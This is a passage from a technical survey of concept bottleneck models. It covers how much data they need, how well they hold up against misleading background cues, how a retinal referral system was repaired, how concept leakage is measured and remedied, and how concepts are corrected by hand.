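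Koh and colleagues retrained their knee models on random subsets of the training x-rays. With about a quarter of the 21,340 x-rays (roughly 5,300), the sequential bottleneck model graded knees about as well as the end-to-end model did with all of them.

The bottleneck model needs fewer x-rays but more labels. It needs ten findings and a grade for each x-ray, or about 59,000 labels for the smaller set, while the end-to-end model needs only 21,340 grades for the full set. The researchers also kept the training settings they had chosen for the full dataset, so the fraction might change if they tuned each model for each subset.

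Concepts did not reduce the amount of training data needed for bird classification by a comparable amount. The joint and end-to-end models were more accurate than the other two bottleneck models at every training-set size, and the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the end-to-end one when photographs were scarce. The difference between the two tasks probably arises because a radiologist's findings add information about a particular knee beyond its grade, while CUB's species-wide annotations only indicate which species resemble each other.

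Koh and colleagues also worked out when concepts should save data in a simplified case. The input has d numbers, and each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ_C². The answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With a large number n of training examples, it is roughly

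end-to-end model: d(σ_Y² + σ_C²) / n

independent bottleneck model: at most (kσ_Y² + dσ_C²) / n.

The end-to-end model has to estimate d weights from answers that contain both kinds of noise. The concept detector also has to weigh all d inputs, but it learns from concept values, which contain only the concept noise. Only the label predictor has to cope with the label noise, and it has just k weights to estimate. Dividing the second line by the first gives

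excess error of bottleneck / excess error of end-to-end ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

Excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a ratio of 0.28 means the bottleneck model needs about 28 percent as many examples to get equally close to the best predictions. The table shows the limit for an input of 100 numbers, with invented noise levels.

| Concepts | Concept noise | Label noise | Upper limit on the ratio |
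|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 |

Concepts save the most data when there are few of them and the input predicts them much better than they predict the answer. Using fewer concepts helps only up to a point. In the second row, cutting the ten concepts to one would lower the limit only to 0.21, because concept noise makes up a fifth of the total.

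The limit never rises above 1 as long as there are no more concepts than input numbers, so concepts appear to do no harm under the calculation's assumptions. These are that the concept set is complete, every relation is linear, and the bottleneck model gets n examples for each of its two steps. The calculation also leaves out annotation mistakes, since "concept noise" here means real variation in the concepts that the input can't explain. More examples can't make up for a missing concept, so a bottleneck model could be ahead with 500 examples and behind with 50,000.

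### Resisting misleading cues

A classifier may learn to recognise a bird by its surroundings. To test this, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, each species has its own kind of background, so every black-billed cuckoo appears on a forest path. In the test pictures, they shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoo appears in a coffee shop instead.

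With the new backgrounds, the end-to-end model got 62.7 percent of the test birds wrong, compared with 48.2 to 49.6 percent for the bottleneck models. Every model had made far fewer mistakes on the ordinary photographs. The end-to-end model had made the fewest there, so its error rate rose the most.

Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts. Suppose 20 of the 200 species, including the cuckoo, have a striped chest, and each species has the same number of photographs. In training, "forest path" and "cuckoo" always occur together, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between "forest path" and "striped chest" is only 0.21, because the other 19 striped species appear in other places. A detector could learn to recognise the cuckoo by memorising one kind of scene, but it would have to memorise 20 kinds to recognise stripes that way.

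This makes the shortcut harder to learn, though it would not for a concept that belonged to a single species. It does not remove the shortcut, because each background still identifies one species and therefore all of its annotations. A detector that memorised the 20 scenes would make no mistakes in training. The detectors probably did use the backgrounds to some extent, since the share of wrong concept values rose from about 3 percent on the ordinary photographs to about 7 percent.

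Sharing doesn't help either when the species that share a concept also share the cue. If every bird with webbed feet appears over water, the detector for webbed feet can learn to detect water instead. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes studies in which concept detectors responded to the background and still marked concepts as present after researchers had masked the relevant part of the picture.

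Sometimes the misleading cue is one of the concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports an experiment in which most training pictures of beds contain cats, while the test pictures contain dogs. When the researchers set the "cat" concept to zero, an ordinary linear concept model no longer recognised any of the beds. A person can easily spot "cat" among the reasons for answering "bed", but deleting it doesn't teach the model what a bed looks like, so the developer still has to retrain the label predictor or find better pictures.

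A side channel can also let the cue back in. TravelingBirds remains in use as a test, for example in *AIM* (2025), and Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, used it to compare models that represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. In many of these models the list varies from picture to picture, so it can carry information about the background. Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed list and adds a picture-specific part, which it multiplies by

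1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. If the detector is completely unsure, p is 0.5 and the picture-specific part disappears. If p is 0.99, 92 percent of it remains.

With an incomplete concept set, MixCEM was more accurate on TravelingBirds than the main alternatives, whether or not the backgrounds had changed. Another model, built on fixed lists, did better on the changed backgrounds when the concept set was complete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that fixed lists help because they block information unrelated to the concepts. MixCEM's protection against changed backgrounds is limited, because a background that makes the detector confidently wrong will leave most of the picture-specific part in place.

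Random specks were harder to handle. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, corrupting 5 percent of the pixels lowered MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5 to 29.7 percent. An earlier model with picture-specific lists fell from 74.4 to 24.1 percent, so MixCEM prevented only a small part of the damage.

### Medical images with reversed cues

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, ran a harsher test on chest x-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They built ten two-class datasets in which the correct class correlates with an irrelevant property in the training images, such as the patient's sex or the hospital, and they reversed the correlation in the test images. For example, the positive x-rays might come from one collection in training and the other in the test, so a model that has learned to recognise the collection will be wrong nearly every time.

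Their concept model, KnoBo, uses 150 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 generated from medical articles, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The x-ray detectors were trained on a separate collection of 377,110 x-rays with clinical reports, from which a language model labeled whether each concept was present. The label predictor is a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs, and training penalizes weights that depart from the direction a language model predicted from medical knowledge.

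The table gives average accuracy in percent. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | X-rays, same link as in training | X-rays, link reversed | Skin, same link | Skin, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 95.6 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |
| KnoBo's concepts plus a side channel | 95.2 | 30.6 | 92.2 | 52.0 |
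| LaBo, concepts chosen from the misleading data | 93.5 | 34.8 | 89.9 | 51.4 |
| Network trained on KnoBo's concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |

KnoBo performed far better than the end-to-end network after the reversal. Its lower accuracy in the first column matters little, because some of the end-to-end network's 96.7 percent probably came from using the irrelevant property. On datasets without a planted cue, KnoBo was more accurate than the end-to-end network on x-rays (73.1 percent compared with 70.2) but less accurate on skin lesions (78.1 percent compared with 84.3).

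Named concepts alone weren't enough. Adding a side channel to KnoBo's concepts eliminated the benefit, and LaBo, which built its concept set from the misleading training data, gained little. LaBo also used scores from a version of CLIP instead of trained detectors, which may explain part of the difference.

The last row of the table suggests that the bottleneck explains only part of KnoBo's gain. The network in that row learned from the same concept data but could use unnamed features, and it came within 4 points of KnoBo on reversed x-rays. Much of the gain on x-rays therefore seems to come from training on concepts in a separate collection, where the planted link didn't exist. The bottleneck mattered more on skin lesions, where the difference was 11 points.

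KnoBo's 58.8 percent on reversed x-rays is also not far above guessing. It scored 38.8 percent when the misleading property was age, and 45.3 percent when the property was whether the patient was standing or lying down. Some of the findings may be more common in older patients or look different when a patient lies down. If so, even an accurate detector of those findings would pass on some information about age or position.

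### Repairing one part of the system

When conditions change, a developer can sometimes retrain one step of a concept model and keep the other. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently a patient at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London needs to be seen. One network turns the scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, including healthy tissues, signs of disease and scanning artefacts. A second network uses only the map to recommend urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation. A clinician can check each named region of the map against the scan, although the map isn't a list of yes-or-no concepts.

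The mapping network learned from 877 scans, with about three of the 128 slices in each labelled by hand. The referral network learned from 14,884 scans with known referral decisions. On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong referral 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 percent for the two best of eight experts working from the same scans. An end-to-end network had the same error rate as the system, so the two-step design did not reduce accuracy here.

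The researchers then tried the system on scans from another manufacturer's device, and nearly half of its referrals were wrong. The mapping network had mislabelled unfamiliar textures as extra layers of the retina. The researchers labelled slices from 152 of the new scans, retrained the mapping network on the old and new scans together, and left the referral network unchanged. They also tried a third device, with only six extra scans.

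| Device | Test cases | Labelled scans added | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 116 | 152 | 46.6% | 3.4% |
| Third | 61 | 6 | 16.4% | 9.8% |

The 3.4 percent error rate on the second device reflects four wrong referrals. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 9 percent, so the repaired system was roughly as good as on the original device, not necessarily better. The improvement on the third device was four cases.

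The repair needed no new referral decisions. De Fauw and colleagues had to work out the correct referrals for their test patients from later clinical records, which don't exist when a hospital has just bought a scanner. But tissue labelling can start with the first scans. To measure how much less data the repair needed, one would also have to retrain the end-to-end network on new scans with referral decisions and see how many it needed.

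The map also made the fault easier to diagnose. The system runs five copies of the mapping network, and on the second device their maps differed strongly, so a clinician could see that the problem lay in reading the scan rather than in deciding on the referral.

Retraining only the mapping network works when the device changes how tissue looks but not what it means for the patient. If the hospital changed its referral rules, the developer would keep the mapping network and replace the referral network. Neither change is enough if the decision comes to depend on something the map leaves out. De Fauw and colleagues note that one label per point may not contain all the information other diagnoses require.

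The label predictor must also work with the new detector's output. If a jointly trained "bone spur" value also reflects other signs of arthritis, replacing its detector with one that measures only bone spurs could make the grades worse. Independent training avoids this problem. De Fauw and colleagues trained their referral network on the first network's maps, and it still worked after the replacement, but a developer can't assume that without retesting the whole system.

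## Leakage: when concept values carry more than their names say

Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes, as when a "bone spur" value also rises with other signs of arthritis. It can easily go unnoticed, as the invented phishing classifier from the discussion of accuracy shows. The classifier's only concept was whether an email asks the reader to open an attachment, and with a yes-or-no value it could classify at most 80 percent of emails correctly. Now suppose the detector gives soft values instead.

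| Emails | Share | Concept value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, no request | 50% | 0.1 | absent |
| Genuine, with a request | 20% | 0.7 | present |
| Phishing, with a request | 30% | 0.9 | present |

After rounding, the detector correctly identifies whether each email contains a request. But a label predictor that answers "phishing" whenever the unrounded value is above 0.8 also labels every email correctly. The model recovers the missing 20 points without a new concept, by using a difference between 0.7 and 0.9 that has nothing to do with whether a request is present.

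The detector can produce this difference without being trained on phishing labels. Requests in phishing emails might be blunter, which would make them easier to recognise and the detector more confident. Under sequential training, the label predictor can then learn the threshold of 0.8. Joint training can make the problem worse because it rewards the detector for widening the difference.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose a genuine email has a value of 0.7 for containing a request. An analyst confirms that it does contain one and sets the value to 1. The answer changes from "genuine" to "phishing", even though the analyst entered a correct value.

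### Concepts that should be useless

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested for leakage with concepts that should have been no help. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Half of the remaining digits were odd, so the model should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

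The researchers had trained the detector first, without odd or even labels, so joint training didn't cause the leakage. The information came from small differences between the soft values. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher "is a 4" value than one that looks nothing like a 4, so the value partly records what the image looks like. That value had a correlation of −0.72 with the weighted sum of pixels that varies most across the images. That sum alone distinguished odd from even digits 86 percent of the time.

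Another experiment used invented data in which the concepts were relevant to the answer but didn't fully determine it. A label predictor given the correct concepts was right 74.5 percent of the time. The concept detector made mistakes on 13 percent of examples, yet a label predictor using its raw outputs was right 95.9 percent of the time. Imperfect descriptions can't normally be more useful than correct ones, so the outputs must have contained information beyond the concepts. When the researchers converted the outputs to values between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5 percent, so the amount of leakage depended partly on a technical choice unrelated to the concepts.

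### Do yes-or-no values leak too?

Rounding every value to yes or no would fix the phishing example, but researchers disagree about whether it removes all leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write that hard models, by definition, cannot leak. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) states that hard values can leak through irrelevant concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write that hard values leak, but less than soft ones, citing Mahinpei and colleagues.

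The original experiment used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to tell odd from even. The concepts were meaningless. For each one, Mahinpei and colleagues drew a random flat boundary through the space of possible images and counted the concept as present in images on one side. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Number of random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
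|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

Soft values did better in every case, and their lead grew from 3 to 14 points, so the experiment does not support the idea that hard values leak more. But 100 meaningless yes-or-no values still raised accuracy from the 50 percent expected by chance to 78 percent. Enough arbitrary measurements can describe an image quite well, as with the random strings of letters used as image concepts.

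With only a few irrelevant concepts, rounding can remove leakage completely. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the first digit experiment with 3s and 4s removed. Accuracy was 67.3 percent with soft values and 50.5 percent, about chance, with hard values.

The two groups disagree mostly because they compare the values with different things. Parisini and colleagues compare them with the annotations. A random boundary's hard value is correct by its own definition, so by this comparison it carries no extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues compare the values with what a person would expect from the concept, and nobody would expect a meaningless concept to predict anything.

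If a detector trained on the CUB bird data recognised the species and copied out the annotations that all images of that species share, a comparison with those annotations would find no leakage. Rounding the concept values to yes or no wouldn't prevent this, because eight such values can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 classes and CUB has only 200 species.

### Measuring leakage

Researchers usually define leakage with mutual information. Let Cᵢ be the annotation for concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's value for it, and Y the answer. Task leakage occurs when the value tells more about the answer than the annotation does:

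I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the value tells more about a different concept j than the annotation does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

In the phishing example, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.881 bits. Knowing whether there is a request removes 0.396 bits of it, while knowing the soft value removes all of it, so the task leakage is the difference, 0.485 bits.

Mahinpei and colleagues found both kinds of leakage in a model trained to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. The concepts were whether each number was positive. When the researchers left out the third concept, a model using only the correct values of the other two could be at most 75 percent accurate. Those values determine the answer only when they agree, which happens half the time, and otherwise the model has to guess. The jointly trained model was more than 90 percent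 accurate. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Some leakage remained even with all three concepts, since each value predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65.

One way to measure leakage is to calculate how much the soft values would tell someone who already knew the annotations:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate this with decision trees:

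1. Train a tree to predict the answer from hard concept annotations.
2. At each endpoint, try to split the examples further using soft values for the concepts already on that path. Keep the same minimum number of examples per endpoint, so that a new split must come from the soft values.
3. Record how many bits of uncertainty each new split removes.

For the phishing emails, the first tree ends at "request present" with 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and a split at a probability of 0.8 removes all of it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found a similar threshold in a bird model with only 45 of CUB's 112 attributes. Its first tree couldn't distinguish red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. The added split separated them by whether the detector gave "solid breast pattern" a probability of at least 70 percent.

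That split may be more reasonable than the one for the emails. A breast can be more or less solid in colour, so a middling value could fairly describe a faint pattern. The measure counts any information missing from the yes-or-no annotation as leakage, even real information about the concept.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the same quantity without a tree. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the annotations and another to predict it from both the annotations and the soft values. The estimated leakage is the reduction in average log loss from adding the soft values. They tested this only on synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, and most estimates moved in the right direction. Some were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. This happened mainly with small datasets, and the choice of classifier made a large difference.

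Parisini and colleagues score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

which is 0.485 / 0.881 = 0.55 for the phishing model. A second score does the same for pairs of concepts by comparing how much their predicted values and their annotations tell about each other. These scores can help a developer find the concepts that are riskiest to correct by hand.

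Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-drawn shapes in the same way, except that the second model's penalty for concept errors was a tenth of the first's. Both scored 100 percent on the concepts and on the answers. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the correct ones, the first model performed as well as a label predictor trained on correct values, but the second was 67 points less accurate.

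Across eight datasets, the task score's correlation with this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, which trains extra networks to predict each concept from the others' values, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older measure also gave high readings for hard models that should have scored zero. The new scores are clearly better, though the correlation of 0.49 on skin lesions leaves most of the variation unexplained.

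Scoring concepts one at a time or in pairs can miss information that appears only when several values are combined. The scores are also reliable only if the annotations are correct. If annotators randomly overlook a fifth of the attachment requests and the detector finds them all, its values will predict phishing better than the annotations do, and it will appear to leak even though it detects only attachment requests.

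### What the remedies cost

Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared several ways of training on three tasks with incomplete concept sets. The first task was to recognise handwritten digits from measurements such as length, thickness and slant, each recorded only as small, medium or large. The second used the 45 bird attributes, and the third used organ-failure scores to predict whether intensive-care patients would survive. All the concept models in the table used the same kind of small neural network as the label predictor. The figures are task accuracy in percent.

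| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard values | 46.3 | 56.1 | 82.7 |
| Soft values, independent training | 45.1 | 53.7 | 82.6 |
| Soft values, sequential training | 52.3 | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| Soft values, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 98.2 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| End-to-end | 100.0 | 84.4 | 92.7 |

Independent training keeps the detector's soft values but trains the label predictor only on zeros and ones, so the predictor can't learn to use the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. On the birds, independent training lowered the score by 11.5 points compared with sequential training, and hard values lowered it by 9.1. On the intensive-care data, neither lowered it by as much as one point, but all the concept models scored at least nine points below the end-to-end model, so leakage evidently did little to make up for the missing concepts.

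The jointly trained digit model almost certainly relied on leakage, since three size categories for each measurement can hardly identify 98 percent of digits. Its concept accuracy was 83.4 percent, compared with 89.9 percent for the hard model. Raising λ, the weight on concept errors, from 0.1 to 100 increased concept accuracy to 90.6 percent but cut task accuracy to 56.1 percent. Parisini and colleagues also found less leakage at higher λ, but the leakage levelled off above zero, and very high values of λ often made training fail.

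Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method uses a decision tree as the label predictor and allows soft values only at the leaves where hard concepts can't separate the classes any further, so a reader can see which answers depend on leakage. This raised accuracy on the birds from 46.5 percent with hard values to 47.4 percent. A tree that could use soft values everywhere reached 55.6 percent, so restricting them this way lost most of the accuracy they can add.

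Hard values can also remove legitimate information. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which all the examples of one class were ambiguous, so a detector's output was uncertain for that class. This uncertainty was a good clue to the class, but rounding removed it, and accuracy fell from 99.7 to 51.9 percent. They raised accuracy to 95.2 percent by running the detector many times with random units switched off, recording a yes or no each time, and averaging the results. Accuracy on the digits with useless concepts stayed at 50.2 percent. On another ambiguous dataset, however, this method reached only 59.5 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for ordinary soft values. The averages are also soft values, so they could still leak on other data.

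Havasi and colleagues proposed two additions to hard models in 2022, which Makonnen and colleagues summarise. One is to predict the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

P(c | x) = P(c₁ | x) P(c₂ | x, c₁) P(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) …

Suppose a blurred photo shows a bird that has either a black head and black wings or a brown head and brown wings, with equal probability. A detector that predicts each concept separately might report a black head with brown wings. Predicting the concepts in sequence keeps the colours consistent, and when someone corrects the head colour, the model can update the wing colour too. Predicting in sequence is slow with many concepts, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues later replaced the sequence with a single probability distribution over all the concepts.

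They also add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values. This gives the model a separate place for information that the concepts leave out, so the label predictor relies less on the named values to carry it. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, the side channel raises accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret and less responsive to corrections. A separate place may also not be enough to prevent leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed value to their model with a missing concept, the value didn't consistently represent that concept, and the named values still leaked.

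They also tested a method that makes the internal representations of different concepts uncorrelated. Leakage remained, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with its square, even though the number determines the square.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc way to limit information. A more gradual approach is to add a penalty based on the information bottleneck, an idea that Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. In general form, training tries to maximise

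I(Ĉ; C) − β I(Ĉ; X),

where X is the raw input and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the phishing example, the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 increases the second term because it carries information about the email. It doesn't increase the first, because the correct value is "present" in both cases. A large enough β therefore pushes the two values together, which can cost accuracy.

The penalties in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* did not lower accuracy on CUB, but CUB's full set of annotations leaves little useful information for a penalty to remove. With an incomplete set, a penalty that removed all leakage would lower accuracy, and the phishing model would go back to 80 percent.

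Adding the missing concepts is the remedy with the least conflict between accuracy and meaning. Ragkousis and Parbhoo measured less leakage on CUB as they included more attributes. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a diagnostic, since a model that does much better with soft values than with hard ones may have the wrong concepts or too few. Experts could then compare examples with different soft values and try to name the difference. In the phishing example, they might discover that the recipients of the 0.7 emails had been expecting an attachment.

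### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, and that the aim should be to control it so that people can still correct the concepts. Developers rarely have a complete concept set, and even models built on automatically generated sets are usually less accurate than end-to-end networks. A model restricted to an incomplete set loses accuracy, which studies suggest people value more than interpretability. He reasons that label predictors therefore need some access to information the concepts leave out if concept models are to be useful in practice.

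Some leaky models already respond well to corrections. Concept embedding models, for instance, represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects one of the lists without erasing the extra information it contains. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the good response as evidence that leakage needn't do harm. Parisini and colleagues agree that such models can leak more and still respond better, but conclude that a good response is weak evidence against leakage.

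He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Divide each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into C̄ᵢ, the part that a correction replaces, and Rᵢ, the rest. Let R be all the remaining parts together, and let −i mean every concept except i. The conditions are

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

Sufficiency means R contains all the information about the answer that the concept set leaves out. Localization means the replaceable part contributes what the concept should contribute. The single soft value in the phishing example fails localization, because changing 0.7 to 1 erases the only sign that the email is genuine. The model could meet both conditions by setting "request" to 1 for both kinds of email and storing the difference in a separate, unnamed value.

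To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

During training, the method replaces every predicted concept value with its annotation, leaves the unnamed information in place, and penalises the model if the answer is still wrong. If Y is the label, C the annotated concepts and R the unnamed information, the lowest loss the label predictor can reach is H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training can't change H(Y | C), so it can lower this limit only by increasing I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that corrections leave R intact and that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach the limit.

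The loss doesn't directly enforce localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to emerge because networks tend to learn simple solutions. When training supplies correct concept values in a fixed place, reading them there is simpler than encoding them somewhere else. To test this, he trained an otherwise ordinary network without penalizing wrong concept values, but overwrote 22 of its internal units with correct bird attributes when calculating L_int. The units' own outputs came to predict those attributes with an average AUC of 0.81.

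His main example is the 22-concept CUB model whose side channel of 500 unnamed values raised accuracy from 47.6 to 73.3 percent. This kind of model barely responded to corrections when trained without L_int, but with L_int its accuracy rose as he corrected more concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than a model with no side channel and all 22 concepts corrected. He saw similar trends on four other tasks, including one that used only 9 of the 85 animal attributes.

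He also checked whether the two models used the concepts in a similar way. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each label predictor. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, even though one model had 522 inputs and the other had 22. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. Two models without side channels that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45. He concludes that if people consider the model without a side channel interpretable, they have little reason not to call the other one interpretable too. Neither can fully explain an answer that depends on missing concepts, and the model with the side channel is much more accurate.

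This is a strong reply to the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. The weight comparison is less convincing. The concept values lie between 0 and 1, but the unnamed values have no fixed scale. Multiplying an unnamed value by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 would move that weight far down the ranking without changing any answer. Many small weights can also add up to more than a few large ones. Five concepts with weights of 2 can contribute at most 10 to a score, while 500 unnamed values of 1 with weights of 0.1 contribute 50. Since the label predictor is linear, a more direct test would be to add up the named and unnamed contributions separately for each photograph.

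The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed values matter a lot. The model with the side channel must be right about at least 25.7 percent of the birds that the other model gets wrong. For many of those birds, the 22 concepts were probably not enough to produce the answer, so listing the five most important ones would be a misleading explanation.

The response to corrections is similarly limited, because it shows that the label predictor uses the concept values but not how much a particular answer depends on them. Concept accuracy doesn't measure this dependence, since a model can predict all of a bird's concepts correctly without using them to predict the label. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't measure his two conditions directly either, since estimating mutual information for so many values is probably impractical.

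He also sets aside the concern that leaked information may include misleading cues, arguing that any neural network can learn these. But blocking such cues is one reason to use a bottleneck. In Yang and colleagues' tests with misleading cues, adding a side channel eliminated the concept model's advantage. L_int wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it rewards any unnamed information that helps predict the training answers.

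Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the value for tumour grade may also encode a clue about this. If a doctor corrects the grade, the clue is lost and the recommendation may change for the wrong reason. Storing the clue in a separate channel would prevent that, but the doctor still couldn't check whether the model was right about the spread.

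## Correcting concepts by hand: what people gain

Suppose a knee model gives an x-ray a severe grade partly because it has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur. The radiologist sees the high "bone spur" value and replaces it with zero, and the label predictor f computes a new grade. The detector g doesn't run again, and the other nine values stay as they were. If S is the set of concepts the person corrects, f receives

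c̃ⱼ = cⱼ if j is in S, and gⱼ(x) otherwise,

where cⱼ is the value the person enters. The new answer is f(c̃).

Correcting a concept by hand is easy on the knee task, where f takes the same severity scores that a radiologist would enter. It is harder with yes-or-no concepts, because many classifiers that use them give f the detector's raw score ℓ instead of a probability. The formula that turned the phishing score into a probability also applies to ℓ, so a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5 and a score of 3 means 0.95. No finite score gives a probability of exactly 1, so someone who is certain that a bird has a striped chest has no obvious number to enter. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

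They suspected that this arbitrary choice made corrections less effective. To check, they trained a joint bird model whose label predictor took probabilities as input. Corrections worked better, but the error rate without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent.

### The first simulated corrections

In the 2020 experiments, Koh and colleagues made the corrections without a radiologist, by copying the correct values from the dataset's annotations. They corrected concepts in the same order for every x-ray, having chosen that order using separate x-rays. Replacing two of the ten findings cut the root mean square error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, grades got slightly worse for the joint model described earlier that gave concept errors too little weight in training.

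Independently trained models gained the most from correction. With all ten findings corrected, they graded knees better than the sequential and joint models, though they did slightly worse with none corrected. They gained more because their label predictor learned from the radiologists' own annotations, which are what a correction supplies. A sequentially trained predictor that has learned to give little weight to unreliable bone-spur values will still do so when a radiologist enters the right value.

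When Koh and colleagues changed f from a small neural network to a weighted sum, correcting the knee findings helped less, even though the models had been about equally accurate before the corrections. They could not explain the difference.

On the bird data, they corrected related attributes together, assuming that a person asked about wing colour would name the colour instead of answering a separate question about each colour. They chose the groups at random and skipped any attribute not visible in the photograph. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. The simulated expert never made a mistake, and the "correct" values were CUB's values for the whole species.

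Koh and colleagues took the knee results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but noted that showing this would take careful studies with people.

### Which concept to ask about first

An expert's time is expensive, so it makes sense to start by correcting the concepts most likely to change the answer. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of choosing them. The simplest is to ask about the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. On CUB, halving the error rate took 12 corrections chosen this way, compared with 43 chosen at random.

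An uncertain concept may still be irrelevant to the answer. If the detector gives "white belly" a probability of 0.5 but the model would name the same species either way, the question wastes the expert's time. Another rule therefore estimates how much each correction would change the prediction:

sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ).

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i, ŷ is the current prediction, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The rule tries both possible values of the concept and weights each result by that value's predicted probability. With 112 concepts, this takes 226 passes through the label predictor, which normally cost far less than an expert's time.

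This rule outperformed the others on SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs that dermatologists annotated with clinical concepts, though its advantage over random choice was smaller than the gains on CUB. No rule was best everywhere, and on artificial data, one designed to make the final answer more certain ranged from worse than random choice to the best practical method, depending on how many classes had similar concepts.

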